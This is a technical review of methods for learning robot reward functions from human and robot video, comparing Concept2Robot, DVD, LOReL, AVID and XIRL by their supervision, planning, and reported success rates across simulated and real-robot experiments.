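# Learning reward functions for robots and agents from video

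## Why robots need learned rewards, and what video can supply

Learning a reward function from video gives a robot a measure of how well it is doing a task without anyone writing that measure by hand. Researchers train a neural network on recordings of people or robots at work and use its output as the score that the robot tries to raise. Most of the work concerns manipulation, such as opening drawers, pushing cups, and turning taps. Five methods from 2019 to 2021 represent the main options. They differ mainly in their supervision, the information the network is given about what a video shows. Researchers still disagree about whether elapsed time in a video measures progress, whether the training data must include failures, and whether a learned score stays reliable once a robot is trained to raise it.

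In reinforcement learning, a robot arm learns a task, such as opening a drawer, by trial and error. At each step, a camera supplies an image, and a policy, a rule for choosing actions (usually a neural network), turns the image into a movement of the gripper. The drawer moves or stays put, the camera supplies a new image, and the reward function assigns the result a number. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over one attempt, called an episode. The formal version is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R and a number of steps T. The goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of R over those steps. Only R specifies that the task is to open the drawer, so an arm trained with a faulty R will learn to do something else well.

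In a simulator, R takes one line of code, because the program already stores how far the drawer has slid out. A physical robot with a camera has no such variable. The LOReL paper, *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), used an arm with four cameras, each producing colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains 12,288 numbers, none of which is the position of the drawer. Engineers can add sensors, and *AVID* (Smith, Dhawan and colleagues, 2019) lists those that earlier projects had resorted to: motion capture for tracking objects, accelerometers for detecting that a door had opened, and thermal cameras for detecting that liquid had been poured.

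A perfect drawer sensor would solve only the easier half of the problem. A reward of 1 for an open drawer and 0 otherwise is correct, but random movements hardly ever open a drawer, so an untrained arm gets almost nothing to learn from. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) plots the simulator's own reward for an attempt in which the arm moves towards a drawer and then collides with it. The reward stays at zero throughout, although the first part of the movement was right.

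The usual remedy is to reward intermediate steps, but for a robot opening a cabinet, somebody then has to decide how much reaching the handle is worth relative to gripping and pulling it. Suraj Nair, first author of the LOReL paper, discusses this problem in a post for SAIL, Stanford's AI laboratory. Even for this simple task, the rewards are hard to balance, and harder still if one rule must work for every cabinet. With the wrong weights, an arm can raise its score without doing the task, for example by hovering at the handle, which is known as reward hacking.

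People could instead watch the recordings and type in scores. The real-robot dataset used by Nair and colleagues has 150,000 frames, so scoring every frame for each of their five test tasks would take 750,000 judgements, all on a consistent scale. A less laborious method is to photograph the open drawer and reward the arm for making its camera image match the photograph. Nair and colleagues tried this in simulation with plain pixel distance. The robot moved its arm to the position shown in the goal image, left the objects alone, and did about as well as a robot acting at random.

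Pixel distance fails as a reward because the robot's arm fills more of the image than the object relevant to the task. Many learned rewards therefore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from images or videos. The network is trained to give similar inputs nearby embeddings. For a robot opening a drawer, "similar" has to mean "equally far along in the task", and the network can only learn this from its training data.

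### What a video leaves out

Video is the obvious source of such data, since people have already filmed themselves doing nearly everything a household robot might need to do. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* that even the largest open robot dataset is far smaller and less diverse than internet video.

A video of a hand opening a drawer doesn't record motor commands, force, or the body's own sense of position. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a review of learning from head-mounted and other body-worn cameras, add that images cannot fully determine the forces and contacts a robot needs to carry out the movement. Plain imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions, which such a video doesn't contain.

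The best argument for extracting a reward from video instead of a policy is that a reward function only has to judge what the images show, and the robot can find its own movements by practice or planning. Robotics researchers still make this argument. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) learns a reward from large sets of human video and then optimises it on the robot, which avoids tracking and copying the path of a human hand.

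Some outcomes are barely visible, which limits this argument. When Smith and colleagues taught a robot to operate a coffee machine, their images did not clearly show whether it had pressed the button. They instead counted any position within 5 cm above the button as a success, because a pre-programmed downward motion from there always pressed it.

Videos also seldom include rewards or failures. Every demonstration in Zakka and colleagues' dataset is a success. An untrained robot spends most of its time in situations that no successful demonstrator visits, such as pressing on the side of the drawer, so the learned score has to extrapolate to them.

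Another problem is the domain gap, the difference in appearance and body between the training videos and what the robot's camera records. Part of the gap comes from differences in kitchens, lighting and camera angles, and the rest comes from embodiment, the body that does the task. Zakka and colleagues give the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand will probably scoop up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. Both finish the task, but they pass through different intermediate states. Editing the video to replace the hand with a gripper would not help much, because it would then show a gripper scooping up five pens at once, which the real gripper may not be able to do.

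The gap is widest for in-the-wild video, which shows people acting in varied everyday places. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) accept noisy footage and widely varying viewpoints to gain breadth. Their method, DVD, takes its human clips from Something-Something-V2, as does *Concept2Robot* (Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2020).

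Qualcomm's *Something-Something v. 2 Dataset* page lists 220,847 short clips in 174 action classes, with 168,913 for training. The class names leave the object blank ("Putting something on a surface"), which suits a reward function because opening a drawer and opening a jar belong to the same class. The clips are more controlled than the phrase "in the wild" suggests, since crowd workers performed the actions on request and the dataset keeps only clips in which five people confirmed that the action matched its description.

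The dataset also contains staged failures, which are rare in human video. Qualcomm's list of classes gives 1,869 clips for "Opening something" and 1,911 for "Pretending to open something without actually opening it". Another 353 clips show someone failing to put an object into a space too small for it. A network can't separate these classes just by detecting a hand near a handle. However, the hands are all human, and a person pretending to open a drawer doesn't fail the way a gripper does when it slips off the handle.

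### Predict, score, choose

A robot can use a learned reward in two ways. It can practise by reinforcement learning until its policy scores well, as in the work of Shao and colleagues and of Zakka and colleagues, or it can use the reward to plan each movement. DVD and LOReL use a form of planning called visual model predictive control. For the instruction "open the left drawer", LOReL plans as follows.

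1. The robot takes a picture of the desk and draws a large number of candidate action sequences at random, each of a fixed length.
2. A video prediction model, which the researchers have trained on the robot's own past recordings, computes the image that each sequence would lead to.
3. The reward function scores each predicted image, together with the starting image and the instruction.
4. A search procedure called the cross-entropy method keeps the best-scoring sequences, draws new candidates that resemble them, and repeats the prediction and scoring.
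5. After several rounds the robot carries out the best sequence.

One variant, DVD, scores a whole predicted video by comparing it with a video of a human. Another, AVID, predicts embeddings instead of images, and its robot carries out only the first action of the highest-scoring sequence before planning again.

The score in step 3 can come from a success classifier, a model that outputs the probability that an image or video shows the task done. To build one for the drawer, a researcher labels pictures of the open drawer as positives and other pictures as negatives. Smith and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as the reward, so a probability of 1 scores 0 and anything lower scores below 0. A false positive, a high score given to behaviour that did not do the task, does more damage here than in a classifier that only sorts recordings, because the planner searches for high scores.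 If one candidate in a thousand gets an undeserved high score, the search will tend to find it.

Planning of this kind also requires robot recordings that include the actions, because the prediction model must learn what those actions do. Nobody has to label the recordings, so this requirement is easy to overlook when a method is presented as needing little labelling. Chen and colleagues trained their prediction model on data the robot had collected by itself in the test environment, so only the reward had to work in an unfamiliar scene. The success rate in such an experiment measures the reward, the prediction model and the search together. To see how much the search alone could achieve, Nair and colleagues also ran the planner with the simulator's true dynamics and true reward.

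### Where the supervision comes from

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is an old problem, called inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Traditional imitation learning assumes a record of the expert's actions as well as of what happened. XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning) does not need the actions. LOReL, by Nair and colleagues, does not need an expert either. Its recordings include random movements and failed attempts, and it assumes only that a written description is true of the video it accompanies.

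According to Nair's post for SAIL, imitation learning needs expert demonstrations, which are expensive to collect at scale. Reinforcement learning from existing recordings can use clumsy data that robots gather on their own, but it needs a reward, which is also expensive. The post proposes two kinds of supervision that the web can supply cheaply, crowd-written descriptions of robot videos and in-the-wild human video. The descriptions can cover many tasks within one environment, and they are easier for workers to provide than numerical scores because workers don't need to know which movements deserve a high reward. Nair hopes the human video will help the reward generalize to environments and tasks that the robot data never covered.

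The table lists what each of the five methods requires. Its robot-data column covers only data used for the reward and excludes data for policies and prediction models.

| Method | Whose video | Label | Robot data for the reward | What specifies the task at test time | Number that comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept2Robot, Shao and colleagues | People, in the wild | Action class of each clip | None | Written instruction and an image of the scene | Classifier's score for the intended action |
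| DVD, Chen and colleagues | People, in the wild, and the robot | Which task each video shows | 120 demonstrations per training task in simulation, 80 on a real robot | One video of a person doing the task | Similarity of two videos, from 0 to 1 |
| LOReL, Nair and colleagues | The robot | Program-written instructions in simulation; 6,000 crowd descriptions for the real robot | 50,000 simulated episodes, 3,000 real ones | Written instruction | Probability that the change completes the instruction, from 0 to 1 |
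| AVID, Smith and colleagues | People, 20 to 30 demonstrations filmed for the task | Frames that a person picks as the end of each stage; key presses during practice | Images of random motion, then of practice | Nothing new: the demonstrations fix the task | Log-probability that the stage is complete |
| XIRL, Zakka and colleagues | Several bodies, all doing one task | None | In the main test, 1,000 demonstrations from each of three other simulated agents | Nothing new: the demonstrations fix the task | Negative distance to the goal embedding |

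Only Concept2Robot and DVD use in-the-wild human video. AVID uses human video that the researchers filmed for the target task, LOReL uses video of the robot itself, and XIRL uses collected demonstrations of a single task. "Learning from video" covers all of these, and the success of one is weak evidence about whether a robot could learn from YouTube. "Cycle consistency" also refers to two different techniques. In AVID, an image translated to another domain and back should return unchanged, while in XIRL, a frame matched to another video and back should return to the same moment.

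The methods also differ in how much of an attempt they score, which limits the tasks their rewards can express. AVID and XIRL score single images, which is enough for "the drawer is open" but not for "move the two objects apart", where success depends on how far apart the objects were at the start. LOReL compares the current image with the first one, so it can handle the second task, but Nair and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish closing a drawer slowly from slamming it. That distinction requires a reward based on the movement as well as its result. Concept2Robot and DVD score video clips, so their inputs at least include the movement.

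## Rewards from human action labels alone (Concept2Robot)

Concept2Robot, by Shao and colleagues, computes a robot arm's reward with an action classifier, a network trained to name what a person is doing in a video clip. The classifier is trained on human clips only, with no video of robots. The method runs it on a clip of the arm and uses its score for the intended action as the reward.

A classifier trained only on clips of human hands can still provide a useful reward for a robot, because reinforcement learning doesn't need accurate scores for every attempt. A policy improves as long as better attempts usually score above worse ones. If the odd look of a metal gripper lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking of the attempts stays the same, and the policy learns the same behavior. The variety of the human clips should also help, since a network that has to classify the same action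 across many hands, objects and rooms can't rely much on any of them and has to use motion. The staged failures in the dataset should also make the classifier sensitive to whether a drawer has actually moved. On this view, the reward can work even if robot clips don't look human, as long as the cues that separate good from bad human clips also separate good from bad robot clips.

### How the two stages work

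The first stage trains a separate policy for each task in a simulator. Singh and Liao, in *Concept2Robot 2.0*, a student project that reused the original code and classifier, describe the parts. The robot is a simulated Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper. Its policy looks at a single image of the scene and commits to a whole movement, which follows the equation

ÿ(t) = k_p (g − y(t)) − k_d ẏ(t) + f(t)

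Here y is the state of the gripper in seven numbers (three for position, three for orientation, one for how far the fingers are open), ẏ is its velocity and ÿ its acceleration. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the gripper towards a goal pose g. The second is a brake that gets stronger with speed, and f(t) is an extra push at each time step that can bend the path. The constants k_p and k_d set the strength of the spring and the brake. The policy outputs g and 49 sets of pushes, 350 numbers in all, and the arm then carries out the movement without using new camera images. In comments published by the conference, a reviewer of Concept2Robot called this a clever way to ensure that the movements are dynamically feasible.

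The simulator renders the result as a video for the classifier to score. The classifier uses 3D convolutions, whose filters slide through time as well as across the picture, so they can respond to motion. In the version of this encoder that Chen and colleagues reused for DVD, each filter spans three consecutive frames.

Each episode has one decision and one score, so this is a contextual bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning that avoids having to work out which of 49 steps earned the reward. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the classifier's score r from the scene, the instruction and the planned movement. Training reduces the squared error (r − Q)², where Q is the critic's prediction, and shifts the policy towards movements with a higher Q. This setup suits a reward computed from whole clips, but training is slow. According to Singh and Liao, the original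 single-task policies usually trained for 100,000 episodes, which took weeks.

Once the single-task policies work, they can produce scenes paired with suitable robot movements, which human video lacks. In the second stage, Shao and colleagues train one policy to imitate all the single-task policies. This combined policy takes a written instruction and an image of the initial scene, and outputs a movement. The second stage has no obvious way to repair a bad reward, so if a single-task policy earned high scores by some trick, the combined policy would learn to copy it.

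### What the robots achieved

Shao and colleagues report that the combined policy learns to perform "a large percentage" of the 78 simulated tasks it trained on, and that it handles variations in the environment. They also show examples of it following new instructions similar to the ones used in training.

A high score from the classifier can't show that the classifier is right, so Shao and colleagues wrote a separate success test by hand for each task. For "putting something behind something", the robot must have moved the object it grasped behind a stationary one. Singh and Liao compare the original success rates on four tasks with those of their own versions. Their strongest version overall replaces the policy's image and text encoders with those of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

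| Task | Original, goal pose only | Original, goal pose and pushes | Singh and Liao, CLIP encoders, goal pose and pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving something closer to something | 87 | 88 | 74.8 |
| Putting something behind something | 43 | 51 | 63.2 |
| Pushing something from left to right | 92 | 95 | 99.8 |
| Pulling something from left to right | 89 | 88 | 99 |

Success rates around 90% on three of the four tasks, without any robot labels, are good evidence that the classifier's ranking carries over from hands to grippers, at least for simple movements. The first two columns show how simple these movements are, since a policy that picks only a goal pose and lets the spring pull the gripper there does nearly as well as one that also shapes the path. In *State of Video Understanding Models as Robot Task Verifiers*, a short student report, Canberk similarly criticizes Concept2Robot's pushing,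 grasping and drawer-opening tasks because the simulated scenes are set up so that a single straight motion is enough.

Putting one object behind another is the hardest of the four tasks, and the reward explains only part of the difficulty. Singh and Liao raised the success rate from 51% to 63.2% with the same classifier and a tenth of the training episodes, so the original policy network must have limited performance. However, they also regularly measured true success during training with the handwritten test and kept the version of each policy that did best on it, which a robot with only the classifier could not do. If a policy had started to exploit the classifier late in training, this procedure would have kept an earlier, better version.

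*Adapt2Reward* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) independently tested the classifier, using visual model predictive control instead of a trained policy. On four simulated tasks, including closing a drawer and moving the handle of a tap, the planner succeeded 33.75% of the time with the classifier's score and 15.25% of the time with random actions. The score clearly carries information, and the video prediction model may have caused some of the planner's failures. In the same test, DVD's success rate ranged from 19% when trained on robot video alone to 40.08% when also trained on human video of nine tasks. The classifier beat three of the four versions of DVD. The comparison favors the classifier, because DVD had no robot video of the test tasks, while the classifier already had a class for pushing something from left to right.

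### A score that depends on 173 other actions

The classifier was built to sort clips, and its output is an awkward thing to maximise. For each of its 174 action classes, the network computes a raw score, or logit, written o. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the intended class j is

p_j = exp(o_j) / Σ_i exp(o_i)

with the sum running over all 174 classes. The reward therefore depends on how well every other label fits the clip. Suppose that a clip of a hand gives "pushing something" a logit of 4 and "pushing something with something" a logit of 2, with all other classes too low to matter. The probability of "pushing something" is 0.88. Now replace the hand with a gripper. If the network treats the metal arm as a tool, the logit of the second class might rise to 5. The first logit is still 4, but its probability falls to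 0.27. Canberk suspected that robot clips suffer from exactly this effect.

A penalty of this kind does harm only if it varies between attempts. It probably does, because the arm's resemblance to a tool depends on how much of it the camera sees and how it moves. A policy could then raise its reward by making the rival labels fit less well, for instance by keeping the arm out of view, without pushing any better. The softmax also cannot reject all the labels at once. When an arm waves about above the table, the softmax still has to divide a total probability of 1 among human actions.

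Using the raw logit o_j as the reward removes the direct influence of all the other classes, including useful ones. A high score for "Pretending to open something without actually opening it" should count against an attempt to open a drawer, but it does so directly only in the softmax. A logit of 4 may also mean different things in two different clips. Adding the same constant to all 174 logits leaves every probability unchanged, so the usual classifier training, which depends only on the probabilities, fixes the differences between logits but not their absolute level.

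Canberk compared the raw logit with the probability using VideoMAE, a later classifier trained on the same 174 classes. A simulated robot made scripted pushes and grasps, with enough randomness that some attempts failed, while five cameras filmed it from different positions. Canberk then measured how well each score correlated with success. In iGibson, one of the two simulators in the reported tests, the logit correlated better with success than the probability did for every task and camera. For pushing a banana, filmed from the right, the correlation was 0.43 for the logit and 0.05 for the probability.

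The results from the other simulator, MuJoCo, are less clear. With one background, the two scores tied from all five cameras. With the other two backgrounds, the probability did better from three of the five cameras, including the most informative ones. Canberk concludes that the raw logit is generally the better choice. That is a fair summary of the iGibson results, but it's weak evidence for a general rule, since the study covers only two kinds of movement and a couple of objects, and it trained no policy on either score.

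### Cameras, distractors and the wrong object

Camera position mattered more than the choice of score. When the robot in iGibson grasped a banana, the correlation between the raw logit and success was 0.87 from a low camera with a side view of the movement, and 0.05 from directly above. No position was best in every test. The correlation from the overhead camera was 0.60 when the robot pushed the banana. For grasping in MuJoCo against a dark wooden background, the correlation was only 0.14 from the low camera but 0.73 from the camera on the right. With a light wooden background, the correlation from the right-hand camera fell to 0.43.

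Canberk suggests filming each attempt from every side in simulation and keeping the highest score. This would help when most cameras have a poor view, but it would also produce more false positives, because a mistakenly high score from any one camera would become the attempt's score.

Yang and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the original Concept2Robot setup. When they moved the camera, success at pushing a box onto a book fell from 91% to 54%, while success at each of three simpler tasks fell by 5 or 6 percentage points. Extra objects on the table did more harm, reducing success from 91% to 37% at pushing a box from left to right and from 97% to 53% at moving one box away from another.

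The labels may explain part of this. Because the class names leave the object blank, the score for "pushing something from left to right" doesn't depend on which object the robot was supposed to push. Yang and colleagues blame these blanks for the classifier's poor results on tasks such as dropping a box onto a book or pushing a box off a book, where success depends on how two particular objects end up. Their reward model did better on most of the 68 tasks they tried. It learned from robot clips as well as human ones, and from descriptions that name the objects. Because it differs from the classifier in several ways, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming the objects.

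Much larger models still have both problems. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) tests general vision-language models, which learn from images or video together with text. In one recording, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 raises its estimate of progress to complete. In another, the robot correctly puts a bottle opener in a drawer and closes it. The same model gives a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the camera on the robot's wrist. The wrist camera never shows the opener going in, so the low score is a defensible judgement of the evidence, but using it as a reward would train the robot as if a successful attempt had failed.

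Even with a perfect view and a single object on the table, an action label doesn't specify when the task is finished. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can distinguish closing a drawer from opening one and still miss that the drawer is only half closed, or that it has slid open again. Similarly, the label for pushing fits a push of two centimetres as well as one of twenty. Canberk got noisier results for pushing than for grasping in iGibson and suspected that the distance threshold for success didn't match what the classifier had learned from human clips. Pushing further may also lower the reward if the clip starts to resemble a different action, even though the robot has done more of what the instruction asked.

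Another limit, noted by Singh and Liao, is that the robot can learn only the finite set of actions for which labels exist. They propose training on instructional videos, with the speaker's words in place of labels. Chen and colleagues specified the task with a video of a person instead of a class from a list. In their own tests, the resulting reward, DVD, worked much better than the Concept2Robot classifier in unfamiliar scenes.

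## Rewards from comparing human and robot videos (DVD)

The Concept2Robot classifier has to evaluate robot videos without having been trained on any. Chen and colleagues kept the human clips for their variety and added a small amount of robot video to train a network to treat grippers and hands as equivalent. They hoped that a network that learned this from drawer tasks would not need robot video of every other task.

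Chen and colleagues also replaced the classifier, which chose among 174 actions, with the Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD), a network that takes two videos and outputs the probability that they show the same task. At test time, one video shows a person doing the task, the other shows the robot's attempt, and the probability is the reward. Specifying a new task takes only a new video, which doesn't need a label.

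### Training on pairs

Each training example consists of three videos: an anchor, a positive that shows the same task, and a negative that shows a different one. If the anchor shows a person opening a jar, the positive might show a robot opening a drawer, since both count as opening something, and the negative might show a person pushing a cup. The human clips come with action labels, and the researchers know which task each robot clip shows, so nobody has to annotate pairs of videos.

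A video encoder turns each clip into an embedding. Chen and colleagues use an encoder of the same kind as Concept2Robot's, already trained on Something-Something-V2, and freeze its weights. A much smaller network, the only part trained on the pairs, takes two embeddings and outputs a score R between 0 and 1. Freezing the encoder suits a method with a few hundred robot clips, because a large encoder could memorise them.

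Training minimises a cross-entropy loss. For an anchor a, a positive p and a negative n, the loss is

L = −[log R(a, p) + log(1 − R(a, n))]

The equation in the paper lacks the leading minus sign, so minimising L as printed would push both scores the wrong way. Suppose the matching pair scores 0.9 and the non-matching pair 0.2. The loss is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8), or about 0.33. Guessing, with a score of 0.5 for both pairs, gives 1.39. Confident mistakes increase the loss the most. If the non-matching pair scored 0.95 instead of 0.2, the loss would rise to 3.10.

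Any of the three videos can show a person or the robot, and the mixture matters because human clips far outnumber robot ones. If pairs were drawn at random from the 1,869 human clips of opening something and the 120 robot demonstrations of it, only about one in nine would combine a human with a robot, yet the planner needs scores for exactly such pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore balance the sampling so that robot clips appear much more often than their share of the data. The negatives must also include mixed pairs. If every human-robot pair in training were a match, the network could learn to label all such pairs "same task" and ignore the movement.

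The robot demonstrations don't have to be good. On their code page, Chen and colleagues call the simulated ones "very imperfect trajectories" and recommend scripted demonstrations to anyone who needs higher quality. A planner produced the simulated demonstrations using the simulator's true reward, so someone had to write a reward function for each training task first. On a physical robot without such a reward, people would have to collect demonstrations another way. DVD saves this work only for new tasks and scenes after training.

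### Planning from a human demonstration

DVD's robot chooses its movements by visual model predictive control. Chen and colleagues first train a video prediction model on 10,000 episodes of random movement. In simulation, the robot plans each 60-frame attempt in three segments of 20 frames. For each segment, it draws 100 random action sequences and predicts the video each would produce. It then carries out the sequence whose predicted video scores highest when DVD compares it with the human demonstration. The example settings on the code page skip the cross-entropy method's refinement rounds, so the robot considers only the initial 100 sequences.

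The training clips have random lengths between 20 and 40 frames, so DVD is trained on some short stretches of movement. The comparison is still odd, because the human video shows a whole action while the first predicted segment may show only the arm approaching the drawer. A planner that considers one segment at a time needs DVD to give a good approach a higher score than a bad one, even though neither shows the task being completed.

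### New scenes

Chen and colleagues tested DVD on a simulated table with a drawer, a tap, a cup and a coffee machine. They used the original scene and three variants. The first changed the colours, the second also moved the camera, and the third rearranged the objects as well. According to the post for SAIL, training on human and robot video together raised the success rate in the unfamiliar scenes by more than 20 percentage points over training on robot video alone.

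In *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* (2023), Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev reran the published DVD code with less helpful robot video, and then with none. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over closing the drawer, pushing the cup and turning the tap. The first row and the 55.1 in the second row come from the original experiments, and the other DVD results come from the rerun.

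| Robot video used to train DVD | Original scene | New colours | Also new viewpoint | Also new arrangement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the target tasks | 65.2 | 62.3 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.2 |
| Of other tasks only | 55.1 | 51.1 | 38.4 | 35.0 | 44.9 |
| None | 43.0 | 44.3 | 32.8 | 27.0 | 36.8 |
| (Random behaviour) | 25.6 | 25.1 | 22.2 | 18.2 | 22.8 |

New colours hardly affect DVD's performance, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the exact look of the training scene. The other changes have a larger effect. With robot video of the target tasks, DVD's lead over random behaviour shrinks from about 40 points in the original scene to 21 in the last one. Some of that loss may come from the video prediction model instead of the reward.

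The last scene is also less new than it looks. According to Chane-Sane and colleagues, the robot demonstrations came from the original scene and a rearranged version of it, so the comparison network had already been trained on some of these objects in different places.

### New tasks

A second experiment uses the original scene but no robot video of the target tasks. Yang and colleagues followed this design in their own tests, using robot video of three other tasks: opening the drawer, pushing the cup from right to left, and poking the cup so lightly that it barely moves. The robot then had to perform target tasks such as closing the drawer.

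Chen and colleagues report an average success rate of 32.7% with robot video only, not far above the 25.6% they report for random behaviour. Adding human video of nine tasks raised the rate to 55.1%, but adding human video of twelve tasks raised it only to 46.0%.

Yang and colleagues found a similar gain in their planning test, where adding nine human tasks roughly doubled DVD's success rate. The rate rose at every step, to 28.3% with three human tasks and 31.9% with six, and the total gain of 21 points is close to the original 22. They did not test more than nine tasks, so their results don't show whether the drop at twelve is real.

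On the project page, Chen and colleagues conclude that DVD is "robust to the number of human video tasks", even when the extra tasks are unrelated to the target. The average success rates fit this if "robust" means that any amount of human video beats none, but the results for individual tasks don't. Success at closing the drawer fell from 67% with robot video only to 32% with twelve human tasks. The average across all three tasks still rose to 46.0%, so the average for the other two must have risen from about 16% to 53%.

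It's hard to say why performance fell when the number of tasks rose from nine to twelve. The extra human classes could have made the network worse at recognising a closing drawer, or the training run could have been unlucky. Chane-Sane and colleagues point out that the spread reported for DVD comes from repeated evaluation runs, while their own results cover four separately trained models. Repeated evaluation measures the variation from the planner's random draws, but not how much the reward would change with retraining, which could easily account for the drop.

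The target tasks were "unseen" only in the sense that the comparison network trained on no video of them. The frozen encoder had already trained on the whole labelled dataset, which includes classes for closing something and for pushing something from left to right. Its embeddings probably separated closing from opening before DVD's own training began. The post for SAIL describes DVD as trained "from scratch", which can be true only of the comparison network. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to compare embeddings in a way that carries over to new tasks when the encoder has already been trained on the actions involved. It doesn't show whether this would work for an action outside the dataset's 174 classes.

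Chane-Sane and colleagues ran a test that helps separate the contributions of the two networks. Using a different controller, they first matched human videos to robot videos by the distance between the encoder's embeddings, without a comparison network. The robot succeeded 44.8% of the time. When they used DVD's comparison network, trained on human pairs only, the success rate rose to 61.0%. The encoder evidently accounts for much of the robot's success, and learning to compare videos improves it further.

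### Twenty tries on a real robot

Chen and colleagues also tried DVD on a WidowX200, a small robot arm, in an unfamiliar scene, using a single human video to specify the task. When the training data included human videos of six tasks, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials in one test and 14 of 20 in another. It succeeded in 5 of 20 with random actions and 4 of 20 when the Concept2Robot classifier replaced DVD as the reward.

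Twenty trials is a small sample. For a success rate near 50%, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a 95% margin of about ±22 percentage points, and it estimates that telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. Thirteen successes are compatible with a true rate of about 44% to 86%. DVD's lead over the classifier is still unlikely to be luck. If the two rewards were equally good and the trials were independent, a gap of nine or more successes would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments. The survey warns that the trials may not be independent, since robot trials often share a setup and an operator.

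Running more trials in the same scene would not tell us much about other scenes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly argues that claims about a robot handling unseen objects should be judged by the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. By the same reasoning, 20 attempts in one unfamiliar scene are good evidence about that scene but only one data point about unfamiliar scenes in general. The simulated experiments add three more scenes, all variations on one table.

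The 13 to 4 comparison with the classifier is also confounded, because DVD had trained on video of the robot and the classifier had not. The result therefore reflects both the robot data and the switch from naming actions to comparing videos. The planner may have hurt the classifier as well. If the real robot planned in short segments, as the simulated one did, the classifier had to score fragments of actions after being trained to name whole ones. In the simulated test by Yang and colleagues, where the classifier beat most versions of DVD, the planner chose whole attempts. Different rewards did better in the two experiments, so how the planner uses the score probably matters about as much as which reward it uses.

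### How much robot video does DVD need?

Robot video is the expensive part of the training data, so it matters how little DVD needs. Chen and colleagues cut the simulated data from 120 demonstrations per task to 20 and conclude that DVD still captures the "functional similarity" between human and robot videos. Collecting 20 demonstrations of a simple task would take perhaps an afternoon.

Removing the robot video altogether reduces success more. In the table above, DVD's average success falls from 55.2% with robot video of the target tasks to 44.9% with robot video of other tasks only and 36.8% with no robot video. Chane-Sane and colleagues call the last figure only slightly better than chance, which somewhat understates a 14-point lead over chance. The results still clearly favour including robot video, especially of the target tasks.

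Their own method, ViP, complicates this conclusion. Instead of a video prediction model, it uses a library of unlabeled recordings of the robot moving randomly, each with an embedding. Given a human video, ViP finds the 1% of recordings that look most like the same task, averages their embeddings, and passes the result to a policy that has learned to reproduce recordings from their embeddings.

With this controller, the comparison network trained without any robot video succeeded 61.0% of the time, against 36.8% with DVD's planner. Adding robot video of other tasks did not improve the success rate, which was 56.8%, although results varied by more than ten points between training runs. Only robot video of the target tasks seemed to help, raising the average to 73.3%. Chane-Sane and colleagues then trained their own similarity measure on human clips alone, by pulling embeddings of the same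 action together and pushing those of different actions apart. This measure reached a success rate of 71.3%.

DVD therefore seems to need robot video partly because of its planner. ViP compares the human video with complete recordings of the robot, while DVD compares it with short predicted clips. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that robot demonstrations matter more when the network has to judge short clips. This is plausible, since 20 frames of an arm moving toward a drawer resemble very little in a dataset of completed human actions. ViP is also much faster, taking less than one second per episode, while DVD takes more than 16.

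In Chane-Sane and colleagues' experiments, ViP did worse when it used only the single best match instead of averaging the top 1%. They suspect that the highest-scoring recording is sometimes misleading. This is a concern for any method that maximises a similarity score, including DVD, whose planner always takes the single best match.

Two of DVD's authors, Finn and Nair, later worked on *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which found a much larger need for robot data, though for training a policy rather than a reward function. The team fine-tuned a robot policy on equal parts human and robot data, with the human data coming from the new situations in which they would test the robot. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and accuracy at sorting eggs by colour from 57% to 78%. But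 the human data helped only if the policy had first trained on robot data with enough variety in scenes, tasks and robot bodies.

This finding doesn't refute DVD's claim that a few robot clips are enough, because a policy has to produce movements while a reward only has to recognise them. The human data were also quite different, since the people wore cameras and Kareer and colleagues tracked their hands in three dimensions. But the finding does make DVD's result look limited to easy tasks. Most later reward models are trained on far more robot data. *Learning from Failure*, by a different team (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), still starts from human video to train a model that estimates progress, but then adapts the model on the robot's own attempts, partly because human video contains few of the failures that robots produce.

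Later work has kept DVD's idea of pairing videos by task, but not its planner. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) uses the pairs to pretrain policies, with a model that learns to predict across two human demonstrations of the same task. This worked better than learning within single videos, and the comparisons suggest that the pairing itself helped, not just the variety of the data.

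### What counts as the same task

DVD's tasks have to be coarse because its planner picks the best of 100 random action sequences, so it can succeed only at things that random movement sometimes achieves. Random behaviour achieved these tasks about a quarter of the time. The success criteria are also loose. In one version of the simulated test, the drawer counts as closed once its opening has shrunk from 0.07 to less than 0.05 in the simulator's units, and the tap counts as turned after moving by 0.01. The tasks don't require a firm grasp or careful placement. With tasks this easy, a set of 100 candidates will usually contain some good ones, so when the robot fails, the cause is probably the video prediction or the reward.

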